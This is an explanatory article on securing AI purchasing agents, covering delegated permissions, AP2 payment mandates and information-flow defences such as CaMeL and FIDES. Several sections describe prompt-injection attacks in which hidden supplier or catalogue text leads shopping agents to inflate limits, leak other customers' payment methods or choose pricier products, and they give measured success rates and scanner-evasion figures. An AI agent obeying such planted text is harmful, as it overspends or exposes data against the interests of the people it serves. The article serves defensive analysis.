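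The company's $1,000 limit applies to the ordering agent even though the manager never mentioned it. The agent can buy five chairs at $200 each, but it has to wait for approval to buy the rest. None of the checks on Nelson's receipt would have revealed this limit.

### Why permissions never grow

Rajagopalan and Rao's main theorem is that no prompt has more permissions than the one it came from. An action is permitted if its resource is on the allowed list and not on the denied list, and if it meets the constraints. Everything on the child's allowed list is also on the parent's, because an intersection can't add anything. The child's denied list includes all of the parent's denials, and its constraints are at least as strict. So the parent could have taken any action that the child may take. Repeating the argument at every step gives

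permissions(P₀) ⊇ permissions(P₁) ⊇ … ⊇ permissions(Pₙ)

where P₀ is the root prompt and ⊇ means "includes all of". Two of the paper's other three theorems follow from the same reasoning: a denial passes to every descendant, and no descendant can reach what the root denied. The fourth is really a design rule, since the verifier simply rejects chains beyond a maximum length. The principle is also older than AI agents. Tallam credits macaroons, credentials to which a holder can add restrictions but not permissions, with putting it into a usable format.

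The theorem assumes that agents derive their policies by the rule, so a verifier has to check that they did. In Rajagopalan and Rao's printed procedure, the verifier checks the caller's signature and accepts the policy the caller supplies. It combines that policy with the tool's and the company's policies, then looks up the resource on the allowed and denied lists. It never compares the supplied policy with the parent's. A compromised ordering agent could therefore leave out the manager's limits and sign the policy, and only the tool's and the company's limits would remain.

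Elsewhere in the paper, the verifier also checks the parent's signature. That signature covers the parent's policy, which the child doesn't copy, so the verifier would have to get the policy from somewhere else. The printed procedure also skips the constraints. An implementer who followed it literally would confirm that the agent may write purchase orders but ignore every dollar figure in the table. These problems are fixable, but they undercut the claim that even an adversarial agent cannot violate the organisation's policies.

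Strict intersection also causes problems in ordinary use. A budgeting agent may need to read the furniture account, which the manager isn't allowed to see. If the agent acts only under her permissions, it can't tell her whether the company can afford the chairs. The company could let it read the account under the agent's own authority and return only "yes" or "no", but somebody has to design that exception. Rajagopalan and Rao consider policy writing their biggest limitation, because the software enforces bad policies as strictly as good ones.

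### Two agents with one budget

Suppose the finance director approves the full $2,000. No supplier has ten chairs in stock, so the purchasing agent creates two ordering agents and sends each to a different supplier. Each inherits the $2,000 cap. If both try to fill the whole order and each finds ten chairs at $200 apiece from a wholesaler, the company gets 20 chairs and a $4,000 bill.

The theorem still holds, because each agent had no more permission than its parent, but it doesn't limit what the children do together. With n agents and a cap of c dollars each, the possible total is n × c, so ten ordering agents could spend $20,000. The limit of ten chairs multiplies in the same way.

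The purchasing agent could divide the budget, say $1,200 for one agent and $800 for the other. This is safe even if the two never communicate, but it can leave money unspent. If the first supplier has only two chairs, $800 of that agent's share is left over while the other agent has already reached its limit.

A shared counter avoids this, provided that nobody can spend between the check and the update. Without that protection, the following could happen:

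```
10:00:00   Agent A reads the counter: $0 spent
10:00:00   Agent B reads the counter: $0 spent
10:00:01   Agent A orders chairs for $2,000
10:00:01   Agent B orders chairs for $2,000
```

The counter has to check and reserve the money in one indivisible operation. Agent A's request would raise the total to $2,000, and agent B's request would then fail. If A's supplier cancelled, the counter would have to release the reservation.

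Muruaga requires this kind of counting. In his model, infrastructure outside the agents updates the budget before each action, and a child starts from what its parent has already used. But his proof covers only a single line of delegation. If two agents split off before any of the budget is used, both start from zero, and only a shared counter will detect that they are exceeding the budget together. Muruaga's six budget limits include delegation depth, irreversible effects and computing cost but not money spent on purchases, so the procurement service would have to add that limit.

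### What a signed paraphrase leaves out

When the purchasing agent rewrites "up to 10 office chairs" as "10 folding chairs", its signature on the new text is valid, the parent link leads back to the manager's order, and the policy permits the purchase. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method does not "verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions".

A signature doesn't show why the agent chose its words either. A supplier might hide a line in its catalogue telling purchasing agents to prefer its most expensive model under $200. If the agent follows that line and writes "Order 10 of the Regent model", the parent field still identifies only the manager's order, not the catalogue. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance*, Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) therefore propose keeping separate records of how content changed and who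 delegated to whom.

Rajagopalan and Rao offer an optional check in which a language model scores how far the latest prompt has strayed from the root. The check might flag folding chairs as poor office chairs, but it would be less likely to flag the Regent, which is an office chair at an acceptable price. They class the check as advisory and describe the model as a measurement tool rather than a security boundary.

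### Protecting what an agent remembers

An agent's memory can steer later purchases without any new instruction from the manager. Rajagopalan and Rao's authenticated context is a record of the conversation, tool results and working state that belongs to one named user or agent. After each operation, the software extends a hash chain:

H(n+1) = SHA-256( H(n) + signature on the request + result )

If an intruder later inserts "this office has approved prices up to $290" into the record, the record no longer matches the stored hashes. Each request also includes a sequence number that must match the current state. An attacker who captured Monday's signed order couldn't submit it again on Tuesday, because the number would have changed.

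A tool can also require signed proof that an earlier step took place. The ordering tool might reject any purchase above $1,000 unless the context contains the finance director's approval, and the service could require that approval to be recent.

The chain protects a result after it enters memory. If the supplier's catalogue itself contains the false sentence about $290, the search tool returns it as an ordinary result, and the software signs it and adds it to the chain. The hashes then prove only that nobody has altered the sentence since it was added.

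### The claim of 100% detection

Rajagopalan and Rao report 100% detection with no false positives and an overhead of 1.8%. They tested 24 attack variants in six categories, which they call exhaustive: injected instructions, disguised text, gradual changes of meaning, poisoned memory, chains of tools and replayed messages.

The paper gives no number of trials, names no models and describes no set of harmless requests for measuring false positives. Its appendix still contains a placeholder asking for brief descriptions of the attacks, several entries are only headings, and full details are promised "upon acceptance". Detecting gradual changes in meaning also depends heavily on the advisory language model, so a perfect score in that category is surprising and needs more evidence than cryptography can supply.

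Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the implementation runs on the company's platform, so he has a commercial interest in the result. The paper is useful for its policy rule and its way of linking prompts. Its detection figure deserves very little weight until someone else can repeat the test.

### Testing the limits with a compromised model

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (August 2026) has a much better evaluation. Muruaga, an independent researcher, has published his code and data, and he discloses ties to three security organisations whose publications he discusses. His system also narrows permissions at each delegation and enforces them outside the model, but it adds a memory of earlier actions. An agent may be allowed to read the company's negotiated prices and to e-mail suppliers, but doing both in one session could leak those prices to a competitor. Muruaga's rules can forbid the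 combination and catch some longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it and then sending the copy.

His main test assumes the attacker already controls the model. He uses AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that pairs office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with attacks. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, his software inserts the exact call the attacker wants. He ran 609 pairs of tasks and attacks with Claude Haiku 4.5, once with his checks and once without. This design measures the checks rather than the model's ability to resist being tricked.

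He also used two static benchmarks, InjecAgent with 1,054 cases and Agent Security Bench (ASB) with 400 attack tools. These tests use no live model. The software only checks whether the rules would block the attacker's tool, so every attack succeeds by definition when the rules are off.

| Benchmark | Type of attack | Success without the checks | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the category | 0% |
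| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent | Data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB | Disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| ASB | Stealthy | 100% | 30.0% |

Of the 18 attacks that got through on AgentDojo, 14 used an action of the same general type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four deleted files, and Muruaga had no rule against reading and then deleting. He had scored his rules for that set of tasks as covering 100% of prohibited outcomes, but the score counts only the outcomes he thought to list. On InjecAgent, removing a single forbidden pair raised data theft from 0% to 39.9%. His proof that forbidden combinations cannot occur also requires a complete list of them.

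The protection makes agents less useful. Over 949 AgentDojo pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve such actions. Under the stricter setting, completion fell most on banking tasks, by 18.8 points. Muruaga wrote separate rules for each domain and corrected faulty ones before the final runs, so a company with new rules and unfamiliar tasks might do worse.

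The public benchmarks provide little evidence about delegation, so Muruaga relies on 99 scenarios of his own, with chains of two to eight steps. All of them came out as he expected. He also designed 24 attack variants that exploit full knowledge of the system, and the system blocked 23. The remaining attack read a document in one session and sent it in another, and the system keeps no memory between sessions.

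Muruaga excludes several kinds of attack from his claims. His system doesn't reliably stop an attack that consists of one harmful action within the agent's permissions, which explains most of the 60.4% in the table. It also doesn't check whether the details of a permitted action are acceptable, and changing ten chairs to 40, or $200 to $290, is an attack on those details. Signed purchase mandates put such figures into the credential, though mandates can be attacked too. In Muruaga's system, the altered chair order would pass as an ordinary purchase unless its impact score were high enough to require human approval. The approval would then apply only to that exact order, and the approver would have to notice that the quantity was wrong.

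## Signed purchase mandates and the attacks on them

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed mandates that include the details Muruaga's checks don't cover, such as quantity and amount. A supplier or digital wallet can then compare an order with the limits the manager approved, without relying on the agent to report them.

Version 0.2 of the protocol came out on 28 April 2026. The first version dealt mainly with purchases that the user approves on the spot. The new one adds purchases that an agent completes alone, as Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) explain in their security analysis, *Beyond the Mandate*.

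### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the chairs, builds the order and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant, here the chair supplier, sets the price and signs the checkout.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the company's payment details and releases a token limited to this purchase.
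- The merchant payment processor takes the payment on the supplier's behalf.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the manager reviews and approves the mandates.

One company may play several or all five of these roles. The shopping agent will normally run on a language model, but the trusted surface must not. Every check on a mandate must run in deterministic code, so that no model decides whether a mandate is valid.

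The Checkout Mandate goes to the supplier and covers what the agent may buy. The Payment Mandate goes to the wallet, the processor and sometimes the card network, and covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. Each mandate has an open form, which sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found, and a closed form, which approves one finished checkout. Earlier papers refer to intent, cart and payment mandates. The intent and cart mandates correspond roughly to the open and closed Checkout Mandates.

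### One hash in both mandates

Before anyone approves the purchase, the supplier signs a checkout listing the items, prices and total. Software hashes the signed checkout and puts the result in both closed mandates. For the chairs, with an invented supplier and a shortened hash, this might look as follows:

```
Checkout signed by the supplier
  10 task chairs at $190, total $1,900
  hash of the above:   9c7e...

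Closed Checkout Mandate
  checkout_hash:       9c7e...

Closed Payment Mandate
  transaction_id:      9c7e...
  payee:               Harbour Office Supply
  payment_amount:      190000 (cents)
  payment_instrument:  company card
```

If the supplier later raises the price to $290, the hash changes and neither mandate matches the new checkout. Nobody can attach the payment approval to a different cart either.

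The wallet can check the payment without seeing the cart, because it needs only the hash. AP2 requires the supplier to use a signature method that gives a different result each time. Otherwise, someone holding the Payment Mandate could find out what the manager bought by requesting signed checkouts for likely purchases and looking for a matching hash.

### Buying with the manager present

Following AP2's *Flow Examples*, a purchase that the manager approves herself would go like this:

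1. The agent builds a cart with the supplier, and the supplier signs the checkout.
2. The agent asks the wallet which cards are available and picks one.
3. The agent drafts both closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface. The manager reads them and confirms with, for example, a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs them.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token.
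5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier. The supplier compares the mandate with the checkout it signed and asks its processor to charge the card.
6. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment.
7. The supplier and the processor each issue a signed receipt containing the hash of the mandate they accepted.

AP2 also allows a "trusted agent provider" model, in which the trusted surface signs in step 3 with a key belonging to the company that provides the agent, rather than the manager's own key. The signature then shows only that this company vouches for her approval. If the procurement service is the provider, she again has to trust the operator's word, which Nelson's delegation receipt was meant to make unnecessary.

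### Buying while she is away

If the manager wants the agent to buy the chairs without her, she approves open mandates before she leaves:

```
Open Checkout Mandate
  line_items:         10 of "task chair, black" or "task chair, grey"
  allowed_merchants:  Harbour Office Supply, Mill Lane Furniture

Open Payment Mandate
  amount_range:       up to 200000 (cents)
  allowed_payees:     Harbour Office Supply, Mill Lane Furniture
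  reference:          hash of the open Checkout Mandate
```

Both mandates also contain the agent's public key, and AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent has found the chairs and the supplier has signed a checkout, the agent signs the closed mandates with its key and presents them with the open ones. The supplier checks the items against the open Checkout Mandate, and the wallet checks the amount and payee against the open Payment Mandate. An order for 40 chairs at $290 would fail both checks.

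If the supplier cannot tell whether an order meets a constraint, it can return an error that brings the manager back to approve the final checkout herself.

Under AP2, an agent that has used an open mandate must not use it for another checkout unless it receives a rejection for the first. This rule is meant to prevent double orders, but it relies on the agent to comply, and the protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker. Aviv and colleagues list reuse of one open mandate across several purchases as a threat and expect the verifiers to prevent it. The wallet is the natural place to keep count, since each order needs a payment token. For repeat purchases, AP2 has a budget constraint that requires the verifier to add up earlier payments.

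Version 0.2 doesn't cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent. If the purchasing agent hands the job to an ordering agent, the procurement service has to supply its own rules for that step.

### What the limits cannot express

The manager asked for up to ten chairs at no more than $200 each. AP2's standard constraints can express neither limit exactly. A line item's quantity in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* is the exact number required, so a supplier with nine chairs in stock could not fill the order, and the agent could not buy five chairs from each of two suppliers under the same mandate. The amount range in AP2's *Payment Mandate* limits the total payment, not the price of each chair.

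The line items also need product identifiers, so the agent has to search the catalogue and choose which chairs to list before it can draft the open mandate. The manager then signs a shortlist that a supplier's catalogue text may already have influenced.

Developers can define new constraints, such as a maximum price per item, but the supplier or wallet must know how to evaluate them. The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the amount range in whole cents, but one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50. A developer who assumed dollars and wrote 2000 for the chairs would set a ceiling of $20.

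### Portable evidence and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard and Google introduced a companion format, Verifiable Intent, on 5 March 2026. Pablo Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, describes it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* as a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, her instructions and the agent's dealings with the merchant. AP2's mandates contain much of the same information. Verifiable Intent's main addition is that a merchant, card network or card issuer can check the evidence without relying on one company's private logs, even if the purchase did not use AP2.

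Verifiable Intent also uses selective disclosure, which lets each party see only the information it needs. In AP2's mandates, for example, the signed text contains a hash for each approved supplier instead of the list itself. Each hash is computed from the supplier's details and a random value. When the agent buys from Harbour, it reveals only Harbour's details and random value. Harbour can recompute the hash and find it in the signed text without learning which competitors are on the list. Without the random values, Harbour could hash its competitors' details and look for matches.

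The record is better evidence of what the user approved than of whether the agent is doing exactly what the user asked, though Fourez presents it as evidence of the latter. He has a commercial interest, since Mastercard plans to build the format into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents. He also suggests that merchants could use the record to decide whether a purchase needs further confirmation, so its value isn't limited to disputes.

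Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Nishant Kaushik, its chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how the parties define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardises how they prove it. FIDO announced its work on agent standards on the day version 0.2 came out. In August 2026, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still listed standardisation as continuing work for two FIDO groups, Agentic Authentication and Payments. AP2 may therefore change between a company adopting it at this stage and its becoming a FIDO standard.

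### A valid mandate for the wrong purchase

A language model still has to infer what the manager wants before anyone can sign a mandate, even though one of AP2's stated principles is "verifiable intent, not inferred action". The model reads her request and the suppliers' product descriptions, chooses the chairs and drafts the mandates. The signatures protect the resulting transaction but not the decision behind it. A mandate also doesn't record which text influenced that decision, which information-flow defences try to track.

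Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) ran a small first test in *Whispers of Wealth*, published in January. They built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave it one task, to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten ordinary trials, it made no unexpected choices. When they hid instructions in a product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's constraints. In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data and succeeded twice.

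The test shows that both attacks are possible, but it gives little evidence of how often they would work. With two successes in ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 6% to 51%. Also, the first attack was scored on product rankings, which come well before a completed payment.

Aviv and colleagues took a broader approach in August, examining AP2 v0.2 role by role. They catalogued 48 threats and grouped them into five families by what each threat corrupts.

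| Family | Threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | 10 | A supplier's text leads the agent to draft a mandate with looser limits |
| Authority spoofing | 9 | A thief signs with a stolen key |
| Supply-chain and trust-root subversion | 13 | The operator unknowingly runs a malicious tool server |
| State-binding failures | 9 | Someone uses the same mandate twice |
| Accountability failures | 7 | A marketplace's name on the mandate hides the actual seller |

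Eight of the 48 reach their "high" band in at least one way of deploying AP2. Each score averages a conventional severity rating and a rating for agent-specific features, both out of ten, and multiplies the result by 0.97 because nobody has observed these attacks in real use:

score = 0.97 × (conventional severity + agentic features) / 2

Poisoning the text an agent reads before signing scores 8.3 for conventional severity and 6.5 for agentic features. Its combined score is 7.2, just above the high-risk threshold of 7.0. Replaying a mandate has a higher conventional severity, 8.9, but scores only 4.0 for agentic features in the simplest deployment, so its combined score is 6.3, which is medium risk. "High-risk" in this catalogue therefore partly means "specific to agents", and a company should not ignore the other 40 threats. The scores also do not account for any protections a company might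 have.

No complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so Aviv and colleagues built their own test system and demonstrated five attacks that together cover the eight high-risk threats. In one, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The supplier claims in its terms that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and the agent copies that figure into the open mandate and omits any restriction on who may receive the money. A second agent is supposed to catch such changes, but a recent update to its instructions allows exceptions that seem justified. The user sees the higher limit described as headroom and approves it. The supplier then charges $80 for the same camera, and the payment passes every check.

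The main proposed remedy is for the trusted surface to show the exact maximum and refuse to sign a mandate whose maximum exceeds the user's stated limit. Software outside the model should also prevent a supplier's text from loosening a restriction. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work in a test system, but don't measure how often they succeed.

### Success rates for three attacks

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) provide such measurements in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, published in September. They ran Google's unmodified sample code for AP2 v0.2 with invented customers and payment details. In their attacks, the user is honest and a malicious merchant controls the product descriptions. The paper still uses the older mandate names.

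| Attack | What it changes | Model | Trials | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | The payment lookup, so that the agent retrieves another customer's payment method | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% (79–96%) |
| Branded Whisper | The signed cart, for example its items, prices or payee | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% (42–69%) |
| Selection Whisper | The agent's choice among genuine products, in favour of a more expensive one | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% (63–81%) |

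These rates aren't directly comparable, because the attacks used different scenarios and the third used a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the successor to the sample agent's default, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On the older model, Selection Whisper succeeded only 23.3% of the time.

Louck and colleagues also improved the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds. With the model unchanged, Vault Whisper's success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and Branded Whisper's from 14% to 34% to 56%. The headline rates therefore describe what a persistent attacker might achieve against an undefended agent, and a first attempt would probably do worse. Selection Whisper's score is based on what the agent recommended, whether or not a payment followed.

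Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper give the agent instructions, which developers can train a model to distrust. Selection Whisper contains a false claim about a product, and the agent reasons from it as if it were true. If such a claim led the purchasing agent to buy ten $195 chairs instead of ten $150 chairs, the company would pay $450 more. The supplier's listed price would still be honest, the total would be correct, and the order would be within the manager's limit.

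Selection Whisper succeeded against seventeen Google models between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time, and against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41.1% of the time. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 1.2%. The model declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third product. This result does not show that it resists the other two attacks.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 61.9% of attempts when its complete answers were counted. It had first appeared to resist every attempt because a length limit cut off its answers before they named a product. In a separate test of the payment lookup on eight models, with 20 trials each, Google's Gemma 4 leaked data 5% of the time and its Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 95%, so a buyer can't infer resistance from the vendor's name.

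The weakness extends beyond AP2. Selection Whisper succeeded in 30 of 30 trials on one unrelated agent framework and 29 of 30 on another, and in none of the control trials. Louck and colleagues also tried it on Google's consumer assistant. The assistant rejected the false claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials when it fetched the same claim from a web page, which is how shopping agents normally get product information.

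### Do constraints bound the loss?

AP2's designers expected some of these attacks. In a security document that Louck and colleagues quote, they concede that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and say that models and agents must be treated as potential attackers. But they say that constraints checked outside the model keep the worst possible loss "strictly bounded".

But the sample agent that Louck and colleagues tested, which handles purchases with the user present, creates both mandates without any constraints, and AP2's software finds no violations when the list of constraints is empty. The omission has some justification, because in this mode AP2 relies on the user to check the finished cart. That check could catch an extra item or an absurd price, but it would be unlikely to catch Selection Whisper, since a cart with ten chairs at $195 doesn't show that the agent passed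 over suitable ones at $150.

The sample agent for purchases made while the user is absent sets two constraints: a list of allowed payees and a range for the amount. Louck and colleagues applied AP2's checks for both constraints to the results of successful attacks on 27 models.

| Change to the purchase | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to another payee | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
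| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A ceiling at the requested price rejected all of them |
| Extra item added without changing the total | 597 | The ceiling accepted all of them |
| More expensive product chosen | 567 | A tight ceiling rejected all of them, but a generous one would not |

Tight constraints can limit the loss. AP2's line-item constraint should also stop many of the extra items, because every item in the checkout must match an entry on the approved list. The sample agent doesn't use this constraint, and it would not detect an accessory bundled into an approved product.

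Constraints can't stop Vault Whisper, because the agent looks up payment methods before there is a mandate to check. The protection constraints offer also depends on who sets them. In the camera example, the wallet would have correctly enforced the $80 ceiling even though the supplier had suggested that figure.

### Blocking two attacks and exposing the third

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). It uses a different check for each attack and mostly doesn't classify merchants' text as malicious or benign.

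To stop Vault Whisper, A-VIP prevents the agent from naming a customer. The agent supplies only the current session's identifier, and the wallet looks up who is logged in. The wallet then returns a single-use token tied to that session, cart and merchant. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that the wallet could also prevent the leak more simply, by refusing lookups for anyone but the logged-in customer. Tying the token to one purchase adds protection against its reuse elsewhere. The researchers reported the attack through the vendor's vulnerability programme, and the vendor accepted it as a moderate-severity bug, with a fix in progress.

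To stop Branded Whisper, the software saves a copy of the product listing when the agent sees it. It later accepts the signed cart only if:

- every item and price matches the saved listing;
- the quantity is no more than the user requested;
- the currency matches and the total equals the sum of the lines;
- the money goes to the merchant that displayed the product.

These checks blocked both attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchase in the tests. But the saved listing is only as reliable as the software that records it. Louck and colleagues assume an honest shopping agent, while AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a company would need to record the listing with separate code that the model can't influence.

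A-VIP also scans text for suspicious instructions as a secondary measure. Attackers who could see the scanner's verdicts and retry got 79% of Branded Whisper instructions and 17% of Vault Whisper instructions past it. The scanner also wrongly flagged 12% of harmless text in one stress test.

These checks accepted all 68 carts from successful Selection Whisper attacks because each cart contained a real product at its displayed price. A-VIP therefore looks for the cheapest product that meets the user's requirements and requests confirmation if the agent has chosen a more expensive one. This rule flagged all 68 carts.

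A-VIP also interrupts people who want the better product. In 24 legitimate requests where the more expensive item was the right choice, it asked for confirmation in all 16 that had no stated budget and in none of the eight that had one. Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary prompts without weakening the protection. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own rule, which treats a stated budget as approval to spend up to that amount. Under that rule, a manager who sets a limit of $200 per chair would get no warning when the agent moved from $150 chairs to $195 ones. Elsewhere, they say that the user must still confirm such purchases when the budget is generous, so it is unclear whether A-VIP would ask her to confirm the order.

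The confirmation also gives no protection when the attacker's chair is the cheapest match, even if it is badly made. When a prompt does appear, the manager has to read it and decide whether the more expensive chair is worth the extra money, and she may be relying on the same misleading product description.

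## Tracing which inputs shaped an output or a command

If the purchasing agent buys ten $195 Regent chairs when $150 chairs would have met the request, the company won't know why it paid more, even if every mandate is valid. The supplier's description may have misled the model, or the saved note about mesh backs may have ruled out the cheaper chair. To find out, an investigator has to trace the purchase back to the texts that influenced it.

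### A vocabulary for lineage

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes the history of a piece of data in terms of entities, activities and agents, which are connected by seven basic relations. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as the manager's order or a catalogue page. An activity, such as a catalogue search, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, such as the manager, or a company, such as the supplier.

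| Relation | Example from the chair order |
|---|---|
| used | The search used the manager's order |
| wasGeneratedBy | The checkout was generated by the supplier's software |
| wasInformedBy | The payment step used something that the checkout step produced |
| wasDerivedFrom | The purchase order derives from the manager's order |
| wasAttributedTo | The catalogue page is the supplier's work |
| wasAssociatedWith | The purchasing agent was responsible for the search |
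| actedOnBehalfOf | The purchasing agent acted for the manager |

The PROV standard predates language models and has no terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them by treating an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, each tool run and model call as an activity, and prompts and responses as entities. Its software wraps the model and its tools, so it automatically records every prompt, response and model setting and links them to the rest of the workflow.

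Souza and colleagues built a system for tracing an AI agent's decisions, designed for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model scores the possible control settings and an agent asks GPT-4o to choose one. Each choice influences the next, so one bad decision can affect thousands of layers. An engineer can trace a faulty decision back to the prompt, scores and sensor data behind it, or forward to every layer it affected. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, and they don't measure how often an engineer would find the right cause.

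### The chairs from request to payment

The lineage of the chair order might run as follows:

1. The manager writes the order.
2. The purchasing agent searches the catalogues on her behalf. The search uses the order and the supplier list, and generates a copy of Harbour Office Supply's page.
3. The agent calls its language model. The call uses the system prompt, the order, the note about mesh backs and Harbour's page, and generates the decision "10 Regent chairs at $195".
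4. Harbour's software uses that decision to generate a signed checkout for $1,950.
5. The manager approves the checkout, and her approval generates the signed mandates.
6. The payment processor uses the mandates, the checkout and a payment token to generate the card payment.

An auditor can follow this trail from the payment back to the decision with some confidence, because both mandates contain the hash of the same checkout. The trail becomes vague at step 3, where the record shows what the model read but not what made it choose the Regent.

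The W3C provenance standard distinguishes between using an input and deriving an output from it. If a painter mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, the painting does not derive from that paint. Under the standard, whoever writes the record decides which inputs had an influence. This is easy for a spreadsheet formula, which lists the cells it reads. A language model can draw on anything in its context when it produces each word, and nothing in the answer marks which parts it used.

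A cautious record therefore lists all the inputs as parents of the decision. If the model read 200 passages, the decision has 200 parents. If the agent then saves a note about the purchase, the note inherits all 200, and so does next month's order. Such a record is rarely wrong, but it is nearly useless to an auditor, who already knew that the catalogue page could have affected the decision.

### Following a supplier's page through labelled software

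One way to get a shorter list of parents is to control what the model reads. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, and ordinary software carries the labels along as the data move. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that list everyone who could have written a text. When software combines two texts, it merges the lists:

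{manager} ∪ {Harbour} = {manager, Harbour}

Secrecy labels, by contrast, list who may read a text. When texts are combined, only readers listed on all of them may read the result.

A model's answer has to inherit the labels of everything in its context. Once the agent has read Harbour's page, its next decision counts as partly Harbour's. A rule that only trusted text may trigger a purchase would then block the order, so the problem with the cautious record now stops the agent from working.

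CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by using two models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain. A privileged model sees the manager's order and descriptions of the tools, but never the catalogue. It writes a short program:

```
page  = read_catalogue("Harbour Office Supply")
chair = quarantined_model("Which task chair under $200
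                           is the best value?", page)
place_order(item=chair, quantity=10)
```

A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the page and answers the question. Suppose the page contains a hidden line telling agents to order 40 chairs and e-mail the company's price list to Harbour. The line may influence the quarantined model's answer, but the program has no step that sends e-mail, and the quantity is already fixed at ten. The software running the program also tracks where each value came from, so it can show that the quantity came from the manager's order and the choice of chair from Harbour's page. This is much more informative than a list of everything the agent read. Before placing the order, the software can check those origins against a policy.

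The page can still change the value of `chair`. If it falsely describes the Regent as the only chair with a safety certificate, the quarantined model may choose the Regent. The lineage will correctly show that the choice came from the page, but not that the claim was false. If the program has a branch for trying a second supplier when stock is low, the page can also determine whether that branch runs.

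FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, is more flexible. Its planning model works one step at a time and receives trusted results directly. When a result would lower the trust level of the conversation, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can query an isolated model about the contents and restrict the answer to, for example, yes or no. An answer that short can't carry an instruction to the planner, but it can still be false, for example if a supplier lies about stock.

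### Tasks completed with and without labels

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Muruaga also used. After they removed misjudged cases, 152 attacks had succeeded against their undefended agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. With those policies on, FIDES also finished far fewer ordinary tasks than the undefended agent when there was no attack.

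| Type of task | Completed without the defence | Completed with FIDES and its policies |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% |
| All 97 tasks, weighted by number | about 82% | about 52% |

Some of these failures are deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES does not let an untrusted file trigger a payment. Others occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary tool calls. Completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

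Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that an agent with CaMeL performs comparably to an undefended one, but other researchers later measured large losses. In *Kairos* (2026), one agent completed 87.0% of AgentDojo tasks without a defence and 40.4% with CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

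In one run in *MetaPermit* (2026), CaMeL blocked the attack but left the user's task unfinished in 5,581 cases, and in 4,706 of these the agent had made at most two tool calls. The low scores seem partly to reflect the model's programming ability, because it often failed to write a program that the software could run. CaMeL should therefore reduce task completion less for models that program better. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

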